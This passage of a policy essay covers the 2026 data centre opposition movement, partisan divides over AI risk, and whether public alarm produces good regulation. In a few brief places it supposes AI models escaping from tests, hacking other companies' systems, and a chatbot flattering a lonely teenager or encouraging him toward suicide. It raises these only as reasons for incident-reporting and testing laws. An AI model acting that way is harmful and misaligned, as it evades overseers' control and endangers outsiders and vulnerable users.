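Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. An hour of argument can evidently persuade some interested beginners, at least in the short term. Kestin and Soares did not measure whether anyone then joined a group, gave money or wrote to a politician.

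### How the data centre movement grew

Opponents of data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have already turned worry into action. Until opinion shifted in February and March 2026, Americans were split about evenly between supporting data centres, opposing them and having no firm view. Lichtenberg reports that by September, they were more opposed to a data centre near their home than to a nuclear plant.

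The issue had begun to affect elections before then. In 2025, anger about electricity bills in Georgia helped Democrats win two seats on the commission that regulates utilities. They won a third in November 2026 and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

Most of the objections to data centres have little to do with what AI systems can do. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity and land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought over these issues for years. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock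 that rural Texans resented giving billions to data centres while officials closed schools for lack of money.

People also saw little benefit for themselves. Mills reports that participants in the pollster Brent Buchanan's focus groups complained that "nobody actually works" in data centres. When they heard that the centres support GPS navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine. European shoppers had reacted similarly to GM soya.

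The number of active groups opposing data centers rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition, found groups in 49 states in its *Q1 2026* report. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, and Maine's came within one House vote of passing. Over the same three months, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025.

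"Blocked or delayed" covers very different outcomes, since a project that opens a year late is a much smaller victory than one that never opens. In February, Sightline, another firm that follows the industry, had only nine cancelled projects in its database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total for the second quarter was also lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion. The movement may have lost some strength, but it may also have had fewer projects to fight. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) described state and local governments restricting data centres before anyone had proposed one. By late September 2026, New York had a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres.

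### Forty wins out of 41

Opponents of data centres won 40 local contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres.

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Piqua banned data centres outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A group called Conserve Ohio, with members from both parties, supported ten changes to city and village charters, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. A community in Wisconsin will now hold a vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the other measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

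Towns with an unpopular project or an organised opposition are more likely to hold a vote, so these results do not mean that 40 out of 41 American towns would vote the same way. Still, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found 71% of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition was not confined to the places that voted. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

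The data centre movement fits the British trial's finding about anger, but framing alone doesn't explain its success. Residents had a known company to oppose, a public meeting to attend and often a date on which they could vote. A neighbour's objection could decide whether the building went up. Someone who fears extinction from AI has no comparable way to act on that fear. A campaign that copied the movement's language but gave people no decision to influence might achieve much less.

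### Does the anger carry over?

The anger may well spread. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people see AI as one of several economic and technological changes that make life less secure. A person who has fought an AI company over a power line may also doubt its promises about safety, much as mad cow disease made Europeans doubt official assurances about GM food. Lichtenberg thinks the anger prepared the public for Jacob Coxon's warning.

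So far, however, the two causes have mostly stayed separate. Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (June 2025) that protests about AI were "disparate and localized" and focused on specific harms rather than larger risks. The data centre groups have since become a national force, but their ballot measures concern megawatts, zoning and construction. None of the measures Trapnell describes would limit which AI models a company may train or require anyone to test them.

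Local anger could replace concern about catastrophe. If a utility made data centres pay the full cost of new power lines, or a developer installed quieter cooling or built elsewhere, many opponents would have what they wanted without any AI system becoming safer. Hoes and Gilardi do not rule this out, because they tested whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms, not the reverse. Researchers could test it by following members of anti-data-centre groups for a year or two and checking whether they became more likely than similar people elsewhere to support AI safety laws.

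Campaigners may be able to win support for moderate AI laws without first convincing people that AI could kill them. Engagious found that participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

### Near-term harms, extinction or both?

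Campaigners who want to lead with near-term harms have better evidence that their approach would mobilise more people. Laws need votes, and far more people will turn out over their children or their bills than over superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public pressure over near-term harms would create "policy demand" for laws that also reduce larger risks. The main objection is that people usually demand a remedy for the harm that made them angry, and that remedy may not reduce the larger risks. The table gives some examples. Its last column is a judgement that could change with the details of a law.

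| What people are angry about | What would satisfy them | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Developers pay for grid upgrades | Almost none |
| A data centre nearby | The company builds elsewhere | Almost none |
| Lost jobs | Wage support, retraining or limits on layoffs | Little |
| Chatbots that harm children | Age checks and the right to sue developers | Some, if liability covers other harms |
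| A model that hacks outsiders | Independent testing and incident reports | Probably larger |

Some people would lead with extinction because of the measures they want. A ban on superintelligence could mean giving up new medicines and a great deal of wealth. A serious chance of everyone dying might justify that, but noise from a cooling system can't. Supporters who joined over electricity bills would have little reason to stay and campaign for a ban. People with other concerns about AI may also be hard to recruit. One campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI expected people who joined for other reasons to come round to extinction. But when the group got its material into a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody responded. The campaigner now thinks every protest should put extinction first.

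ControlAI's meetings with British politicians show that direct talk about extinction can work in private. One objection is that it has not worked on the public, and raising people's estimates of the risk may not help. A quarter of American voters in the June 2026 poll already thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues. They may have enough reasons to fear the risk but lack something to do about it.

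A third group wants to combine the two, as the second Engagious script did. Mentioning present harms shows that the speaker understands people's lives, the Hugging Face story makes a catastrophe believable, and the proposed laws give the audience something to support. Activists tried a version of this in February 2026, when PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, brought equal numbers to a march of about 300 people in London. That was a record for a protest about AI risks, but tiny compared with the data centre campaigns.

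The greatest danger for a joint campaign is that its bill passes without the measures on catastrophic risk. Suppose a bill combines chatbot rules for children, help with electricity costs and independent tests for dangerous AI systems. If its sponsor drops the tests to win a few more votes, most of the coalition will still get what it wanted. Kefauver's drug bill lost its patent provisions in a similar way. Campaigners can reduce this danger by choosing measures that address both current harms and catastrophic risks. For example, a law that makes companies report serious incidents could cover both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself and a model that escapes from a test.

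All three approaches risk misleading people. A campaigner who fears extinction can tell a town meeting the truth about its water supply and still mislead residents about why he came. A fair test is whether he would mind if they read his grant application. If an opponent showed it to them first, they might also stop trusting what he said about the water. Campaigners who lead with extinction can mislead people by sounding certain, when researchers' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to well over 50%. Campaigners who move from a child's death to human extinction in one speech can imply that both have the same cause, although a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager and a model that breaks into another company's systems may need different technical fixes.

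## Would AI risk split the parties?

Whether campaigners focus on electricity bills, jobs or extinction affects which voters they reach, because voters already associate some of these subjects with one party. So far, AI catastrophic risk causes more division within each American party than between the two. But Democratic and Republican voters have moved apart on the issue since 2023, and the history of climate politics suggests that a small gap can become a wide one within a decade.

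### How politicians' cues divide voters

Parties can fight over an issue on which their voters agree, such as inflation. An issue becomes polarised when voters learn that the parties want different things and then side with their own party.

Edward Carmines and James Stimson traced this process for race in *Issue Evolution* (1989). In 1964, a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act. But Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed it, and Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate that year, had voted against it. In Carmines and Stimson's account, politicians moved first, party activists followed, and ordinary voters gradually changed their views or their party.

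Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, replies that voters drove the split at least as much as leaders did. Once the parties' positions were clear, people moved to the party that already matched their beliefs. If leaders drive the process, a few prominent politicians could quickly divide the public over AI, but if voters sort themselves, they will divide according to what they already think about technology and regulation, whoever leads the parties.

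Climate change is the standard recent example of an issue that came to split the parties. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. The next year, Gallup found that nearly half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

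Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty in late 1997. Strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it, while the averages hardly changed. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republicans became sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians. If so, a campaign on AI could lose Republicans simply because its best-known supporters were Democrats.

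### What happened in the state legislatures

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, is the most detailed study of this process in AI policy, and it covers the years before most voters had heard of ChatGPT. It combines a survey of state legislators with four case studies of laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. It examines four possible triggers of a party split: how people define the problem, which policy tool a bill uses, who takes part in the debate, and which policy area the bill falls into.

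A survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 drew replies from only 129 offices in 44 states, or about 2%. None were in California, where many of the largest AI companies are based. Of those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed more on how to do it, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to lighter oversight.

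The apparent agreement between the parties is uncertain because the survey included only about 43 Democrats and could easily have missed a true gap of 15 points.

The case studies show legislators reacting to particular bills. Idaho's bill covered software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and required only that the public be able to inspect it. The bill passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which would lose customers if courts released more people without bail, also helped the bill.

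Illinois moved in the opposite direction. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though the amendment contained no means of enforcement.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI set the insurance industry against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics had supported the facial recognition bill, and almost nobody from the industry had testified against it.

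Jacobson and colleagues think it also helped that the bill covered schools as well as the police, whose powers already divided the parties. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for the tactic of placing a bill on a new subject in whichever policy area offers the least resistance.

The idea is plausible, but four cases cannot isolate the cause. The two Colorado bills differed not only in policy area but also in witnesses, opponents and the problem they addressed. The study also includes only measures that passed, so it leaves out any bills that party conflict killed. None of the four measures was about catastrophe. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement was shallow. Democrats may have seen a consent rule as a first step, while Republicans may have accepted it to avoid stricter rules.

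### How far apart are the voters?

In 2023, YouGov found that worry about AI wiping out humanity was about as common among liberals (42%) as among conservatives (45%). By 2026, it had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

This does not prove that conservatives ignored their leaders, because the White House also changed hands, and people may worry more about AI when the other party is in charge of it. If the news had raised concern by 9 points in both groups, and the change of president had added 10 points among liberals and subtracted 10 among conservatives, liberal concern would have risen by 19 points and conservative concern would have fallen by one, which is what happened. If that explanation is right, some of the gap would close under a Democratic president.

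In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports equal concern but different views on regulation. YouGov did find a partisan gap in *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, where 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans worried that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

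The table shows how much the gap depends on the question. The first row comes from YouGov's September 2026 poll, and the second from the AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The next two come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summer survey of 1,320 adults. The row on formal review comes from an AI Policy Institute poll reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, and the last two come from *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters.

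| View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| Support formal review of the most advanced models before release | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Put safety before innovation | 80 | 73 | 7 |
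| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4 | 40 | 36 |

Most Republicans take the same side as most Democrats on AI, except on the seriousness of the risks and on Trump. The parties' voters differ mainly in how strongly they feel. Republicans' loyalty to Trump is limited on AI, since 77% approved of him as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure.

Data centres provide the best evidence that opposition can grow in both parties. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local construction rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The November ballot results also suggest this, since they were similar in Republican and Democratic areas. Democrats alone can't explain a large majority in a Republican town. If a town's voters were 75% Republican and 25% Democratic, and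 every Democrat voted for a ban, it would still need the votes of 60% of Republicans to reach 70%.

Voters have not settled on which party they trust with AI. Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, reported in Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). A week later, Democrats had a significant advantage in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. Democrats also led by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), but 16% of respondents had no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on the six other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, which let people choose neither party, Democrats led by only 23% to 21%.

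### The divisions inside each party

Saunders sorts politicians and donors into four groups, with supporters and critics of AI in each party. The Democratic critics he lists include Bernie Sanders and the unions, who fear for workers, and former officials who wanted to break up large technology companies. Among Republicans, he puts Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon with the critics, and Vice President JD Vance and several technology investors with the supporters.

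The map helps identify possible alliances, but whether politicians are for or against AI is a poor guide to their views on catastrophic risk. They can want more AI and still want strict tests for the most powerful systems. The map places Alex Bores among the pro-AI Democrats, for example, although he co-wrote New York's safety law and the industry's largest super PAC campaigned to defeat him.

As Saunders points out, the critics in the two parties often agree about who is to blame but not about the remedy. In September 2025, Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing compulsory federal testing of advanced AI. That December, Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres, partly to protect workers.

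Ted Cruz is harder to classify. In September 2025, he proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, but a year later he called the risk of extinction "scary as hell". These positions are consistent with each other if he thinks ordinary regulation slows useful products and does little about the worst dangers.

The Trump administration has mostly favoured rapid AI development. In Paris in February 2025, Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety" (quoted by Jacobson and colleagues). In September 2026, Trump resisted calls for a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders report. But in June the administration had suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, so it will restrict AI companies when it sees a threat to national security.

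### What changes with more than two parties

Five British parties each won more than 6% of the vote in 2024, but the clearest division over superintelligence is between ministers and backbenchers. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, and the Labour government declined to back a ban that a Labour MP had proposed.

Studies of the British press give mixed results. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites a 2018 study in which right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. A 2023 study of headlines found no strong polarisation. Both studies are too old to show how the press treated the warnings of 2026.

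Sweden's 1980 nuclear referendum shows how an issue can cut across left and right. The Centre Party, which led a non-socialist government, campaigned alongside the Communists for the fastest phase-out. The Social Democrats and the Liberals supported a slower one, and the conservative Moderates backed a third option. Sweden had enough parties for voters to find one that matched their views on nuclear power. Americans whose views on AI don't fit the left-right divide have to fight for influence inside two parties.

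### Which triggers are active now?

Voters divide over AI when the problem is defined in terms of China or the environment. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but that they differ more on environmental harm and foreign competition. China matters most for catastrophic risk, because a unilateral slowdown could let it catch up. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people in the Politico poll split over whether to risk China catching up, and that many of Trump's voters wanted to keep the American lead.

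The news media may reinforce these differences. Allaham and colleagues studied articles from 2022 to 2024 and found that right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones gave most attention to its social, economic and environmental effects. Republicans may therefore be more receptive to warnings about a terrorist using AI to design a disease than to warnings about a data centre's emissions.

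Voters take strong cues from Trump himself. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a survey in which 36% of voters had confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 57% of supporters of his MAGA movement. But those supporters may trust a government run by their own side, whatever it does about AI.

The choice of policy tool will probably divide the parties more once Congress debates details. Most Republicans support a formal review of advanced models, but a bill would have to specify who carries it out, what it costs and whether officials can block a release. State legislators disagreed on choices like these. AI developers are also better organised than they were in Colorado in 2022, though they give money to both parties and so have some reason to prevent a split.

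Legislators can still choose whether to treat AI as a matter of child protection, electricity or national security. National security is probably the best place for a bipartisan law on catastrophic risk, because it fits Republican worries about misuse and foreign theft. The danger is that national security committees could decide that the safest course is to build AI faster than China.

### Would a split help?

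A fight between the parties could make AI more prominent by giving reporters a regular story and voters a reason to think the election will affect AI policy. Agreement between the parties has achieved little so far. Congress has passed no major AI safety law, even though large majorities in both parties support one.

Climate change suggests that polarisation is not enough to raise salience. The parties were already far apart on the issue in 2008, yet in the 2009 survey only 1% of Americans named global warming or the environment as the country's most important problem. It later became much more important to one side. In August 2020, Pew found that 68% of Joe Biden's supporters but only 11% of Trump's called climate change very important to their vote.

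A law that only one party supports is also harder to pass and easier to undo. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats therefore can't pass an AI safety law without Republican help before Trump's term ends in January 2029. They passed their main climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes by using a special budget procedure, and Republicans cut back many of its tax credits in 2025. That procedure covers taxes and spending, so it would be a poor fit for a rule requiring companies to test their models.

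Polarisation would probably make AI more important to Democratic voters but make a federal law less likely for at least two years. States controlled by one party could still act, as California and New York have done. The 2028 presidential primaries could decide how far the parties split. A split would be less likely if a leading Republican campaigned for AI safety. If the two nominees disagreed about slowing down AI, voters would have a much clearer cue from their parties than they have now.

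## Does mass attention produce good policy?

Even if the parties agree on a law about AI catastrophic risk, it may be a bad law. A good law acts on whatever causes the danger, and its benefits justify the expense and the useful things people give up. Officials can enforce it, and it lasts after attention fades. A law can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a town can easily enforce a ban on data centres because they are hard to hide, but the ban does nothing about models that companies train elsewhere.

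It is especially hard to judge whether a policy is proportionate to the risk when the risk comes from AI. Suppose independent tests cost $2 billion a year and reduce the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten million people by one in 10,000. They would save an average of 1,000 lives a year, and at $10 million a life the benefit would be $10 billion. If the tests reduced the chance by only one in 100,000, the benefit would be $1 billion, half of what they cost. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

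### How a false alarm can spread

The best-known account of how public alarm leads to bad laws is *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It describes how repeating a claim about a danger makes it seem more plausible to others. People who know little about the risk rely on what others appear to believe, while people with doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

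Suppose neighbours each get a private hint about whether a waste site is dangerous, and each hint is right two times in three. They start out thinking the site is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and they speak in turn. If the first two say it is dangerous, the third should agree even if her own hint says it is safe, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so a hundred people can agree on the strength of two hints. If the site is safe, the first two hints will both be wrong one time in nine.

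Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978, after frightening newspaper stories, a resident named Lois Gibbs organised her neighbours, and the state declared an emergency. In May 1980, the press reported a leaked study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Some residents then held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Scientists eventually rejected the study. Congress passed the Superfund law on waste sites in 1980 and had allocated $13.6 billion to it by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the money could have saved many more lives if governments had spent it on other dangers, such as poor diet.

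Events moved faster in their other examples. In 1989, an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical used on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The Environmental Protection Agency eventually put the figure at one in 250,000, but many shops and schools had already removed apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, a White House commission proposed extensive anti-terrorism measures in 45 days, although nobody had found evidence of a bomb and investigators later blamed fuel vapour in a tank.

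Kuran and Sunstein chose cases that illustrate their argument, and one of them, Love Canal, supports it less clearly than it seemed to in 1999. A New York State study published in 2011 found more premature births than expected among babies born there before the emergency. The same year, Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found that Superfund clean-ups reduced birth defects by 20% to 25% among babies whose mothers lived nearby. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that campaigns to draw public attention to a risk often do good by overcoming indifference to neglected problems.

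A true belief can spread the same way as a false one. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe rely on what a few insiders have said, but the insiders may be right. Social pressure can also hide a real danger, as it may have done while politicians avoided talking about extinction for fear of sounding eccentric.

To limit harmful cascades, Kuran and Sunstein recommend scientific review, cost-benefit analysis and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticise Sunstein's reliance on expert cost-benefit analysis, arguing that disputes about risk are partly about values. Experts can estimate the chance that an AI model will escape from a test, but they have no special authority on how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting for new medicines.

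### Laws written in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that financial crises regularly produce bad laws. She says legislators feel they have to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt whatever proposals are available. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at large companies, included rules on auditors that supporters of the rules had promoted for years. Romano finds little evidence that these rules prevented failed audits.

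Congress can also leave difficult decisions to regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required regulators to write 400 rules and conduct 87 studies. After a year, they had missed 104 deadlines. Legislators could take credit if the rules worked and blame the regulators if they didn't.

Romano's work qualifies Kingdon's advice to have a solution ready, because a ready proposal may have been written for a different problem. It also shows that durability can be a fault in a law, since Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one expensive requirement of Sarbanes-Oxley. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a one-way ratchet, in which each crisis adds rules and few are ever removed. Romano proposes giving such laws an expiry date, so that Congress has to review them, and letting regulators grant exemptions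 and try small experiments.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a crisis is one of the few times ordinary investors can defeat the financial industry. An expiry date would give lobbyists a chance to kill the law after the public had stopped watching. An AI law could reduce this danger by letting only its technical details expire. For example, the duty to test powerful models could be permanent, while Congress or a regulator would have to renew the definition of "powerful" every two years.

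### What happens out of public view

Low attention has drawbacks too. Culpepper found that business has more influence over subjects the public ignores, a finding he restates in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010). This gives the companies a rule would restrict an advantage in writing it, though it doesn't mean the resulting rules are always bad.

In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviews Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee about how scandals can reduce that advantage. According to a review of their book in Prospect, even the 2008 crash did not by itself produce strong financial regulation. In 2010, while Republicans were blocking the Dodd-Frank bill, Senator Carl Levin obtained about two million emails from Goldman Sachs. His staff found employees crudely disparaging an investment that the bank was selling to its clients. Republican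 resistance collapsed within days because few senators wanted to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee used surveys in six countries to test whether news of bank scandals changes what voters want. Lee told Grossmann that reading real stories about corporate scandals consistently raised support for regulation. Stories that focused on victims raised support no more than stories that only described what the company had done.

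Culpepper expects companies to recover some of what they lose. In 2018, Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. The exemptions count against Romano's idea of a one-way ratchet.

### A drug law that waited five years

The American drug law of 1938 shows what attention can add to a bill that specialists have already prepared. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the law to examine the common belief that regulation follows tragedy. A senator introduced the original bill in 1933. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, recalls in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the New York Times seems to have put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He thought newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising.

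The bill got little public attention, and the affected industries fought it in committee for years. They helped keep control of advertising away from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and apple growers pushed to make limits on pesticide residues easier to challenge in court.

In 1937, a company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without checking whether the liquid in it was poisonous, and about 100 people died. The FDA could seize it only because the name "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Cavers thought the 1933 bill might not have prevented the disaster. Congress therefore added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it.

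The FDA credits public outcry with reshaping the drug rules and pushing the bill through Congress. Cavers's account supports the first claim better than the second, since he had seldom doubted that some law would pass. Carpenter questions how spontaneous the outcry was in a later book on the FDA. According to a review in Asterisk, the deaths got limited coverage until an official report described the death of a young girl. The review adds that the FDA already wanted the power to approve drugs before the disaster. This fits Cavers's account, because he thought a more ambitious system of control had been politically impossible.

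The safety requirement was a good rule. It addressed the failure that had killed people by requiring a test that any careful company would have done. It was still in force when Frances Kelsey used it to keep thalidomide off the American market. But the outcry did not undo the industry's other victories. In March 1938, months after the deaths, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission control of drug advertising, as the industry had wanted.

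### Dangerous dogs and ready bills

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is a standard example of a bad law made in a hurry. Parliament passed it just over two months after a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl. The law banned four types of dog, but owners and prosecutors then argued in court about which dogs counted as pit bulls. The ban did not stop other types of dog from biting people, and hospital admissions for dog bites in England later rose.

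In *Pavlovian Policy Responses to Media Feeding Frenzies?* (2002), Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood compared the British law with Germany's response after two dogs killed a boy in Hamburg in 2000. Both countries acted quickly under press pressure, but existing institutions also shaped what they did. In Germany, for instance, the states held much of the responsibility and adopted different rules. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, likewise found no standard response to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Balleisen and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for investigations before a disaster, so they can learn its causes before choosing a remedy.

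The largest difference between the drug law and the dog law is that Congress had already spent years on a broader bill and could add a specific rule to it. The European Parliament was also considering a privacy bill, which technology companies had been weakening, when Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how American and British intelligence agencies obtained data from such companies. Culpepper told Grossmann that public anger turned the bill into the toughest privacy law in the world. The Obama administration had no bill ready, and neither companies nor privacy groups liked the one it later produced.

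Readiness does not help if people disagree about the cause. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Americans agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning media blamed weak regulation while right-leaning media blamed his morals, so the scandal produced no shared demand for a law. An AI accident could also fail to produce a shared demand if one side blamed the developer and the other a careless customer.

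### Should AI safety stay out of the spotlight?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks safety campaigners should be much more cautious about seeking attention. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an aspect of AI becomes politically prominent, policy on it depends more on the public mood than on the merits of each proposal. If voters come to fear that AI is taking jobs, they will blame it for unemployment whatever the real cause. Politicians will also fit AI into their existing causes. A critic of large corporations, for example, will propose measures that hurt them, whether or not these make AI safer.

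Leicht accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, need mass attention. Attention is also good at stopping proposals. It helped defeat attempts to block state AI laws, because the opponents only had to agree on what they disliked. But he thinks rules for the most advanced AI systems need to be precise, and that roughly right rules could do more harm than good. For instance, strict controls on releasing models could lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public would have less influence over them.

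One objection is that AI companies will block careful rules unless voters force them to accept some. Leicht replies that campaigners for AI regulation have money, expertise and access to officials, unlike the small groups that once fought the tobacco industry. He also warns companies that if they refuse to compromise, those campaigners will stir up public anger, and the resulting laws will be worse for everyone.

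His warning works only if companies expect the public to get involved. Suppose a moderate testing law would cost a company $1 billion and a harsh one would cost $10 billion. If refusing to compromise carries a 20% chance of the harsh law, refusal costs $2 billion on average, so the company should accept the moderate one. If campaigners keep the subject quiet and the chance falls to 5%, refusal costs only $500 million on average, and the company should keep fighting.

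California offers a partial test. In 2024 the governor vetoed Scott Wiener's first safety bill, which much of the industry opposed, and asked a group of experts for advice. The law that followed in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Specialists reached this compromise without a mass movement, as Leicht would hope. But the law doesn't require the independent audits that were in the vetoed bill, so the public still has to rely largely on what companies report about themselves.

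Leicht admits that delaying public involvement troubles him on democratic grounds. He thinks elected representatives should try to work out a solution first, with voters judging the results by the next presidential election at the latest. This sequence is reasonable for the details of a testing rule but harder to defend for deciding how much risk to accept, because voters cannot reverse a catastrophe at the next election.

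His case is strongest on who drafts a law. Specialists can draft a bill quietly for years, as the FDA's allies did, and campaigners can seek public attention when the bill is ready and companies are blocking it. But nobody can schedule a surge of attention like the one in September 2026.

### What governments did in 2026

The US government took its most forceful action before that surge. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that set out a voluntary scheme for companies to let officials examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which the company withdrew until 1 July.

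Mass attention cannot have been the main cause of the order, since only 6% of voters at the time ranked any AI issue among their top two. Early access to models could help officials find dangerous abilities before criminals do. But the process was abrupt, and a later president could cancel the order. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still keeping the testing framework's details secret in November. Policy made without mass attention can therefore be as unpredictable as the populist policy that worries Leicht.

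Public alarm plausibly helped produce the autumn agreement between the White House and six AI companies, because both sides had reason to show they were responding. But such an agreement is hard to enforce without a law behind it. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and others joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their commitments, and gave them an average score of about 50%.

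Three proposals in Congress would create binding powers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. They differ most in how well they fit the risk:

- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have less guidance on what they must do.
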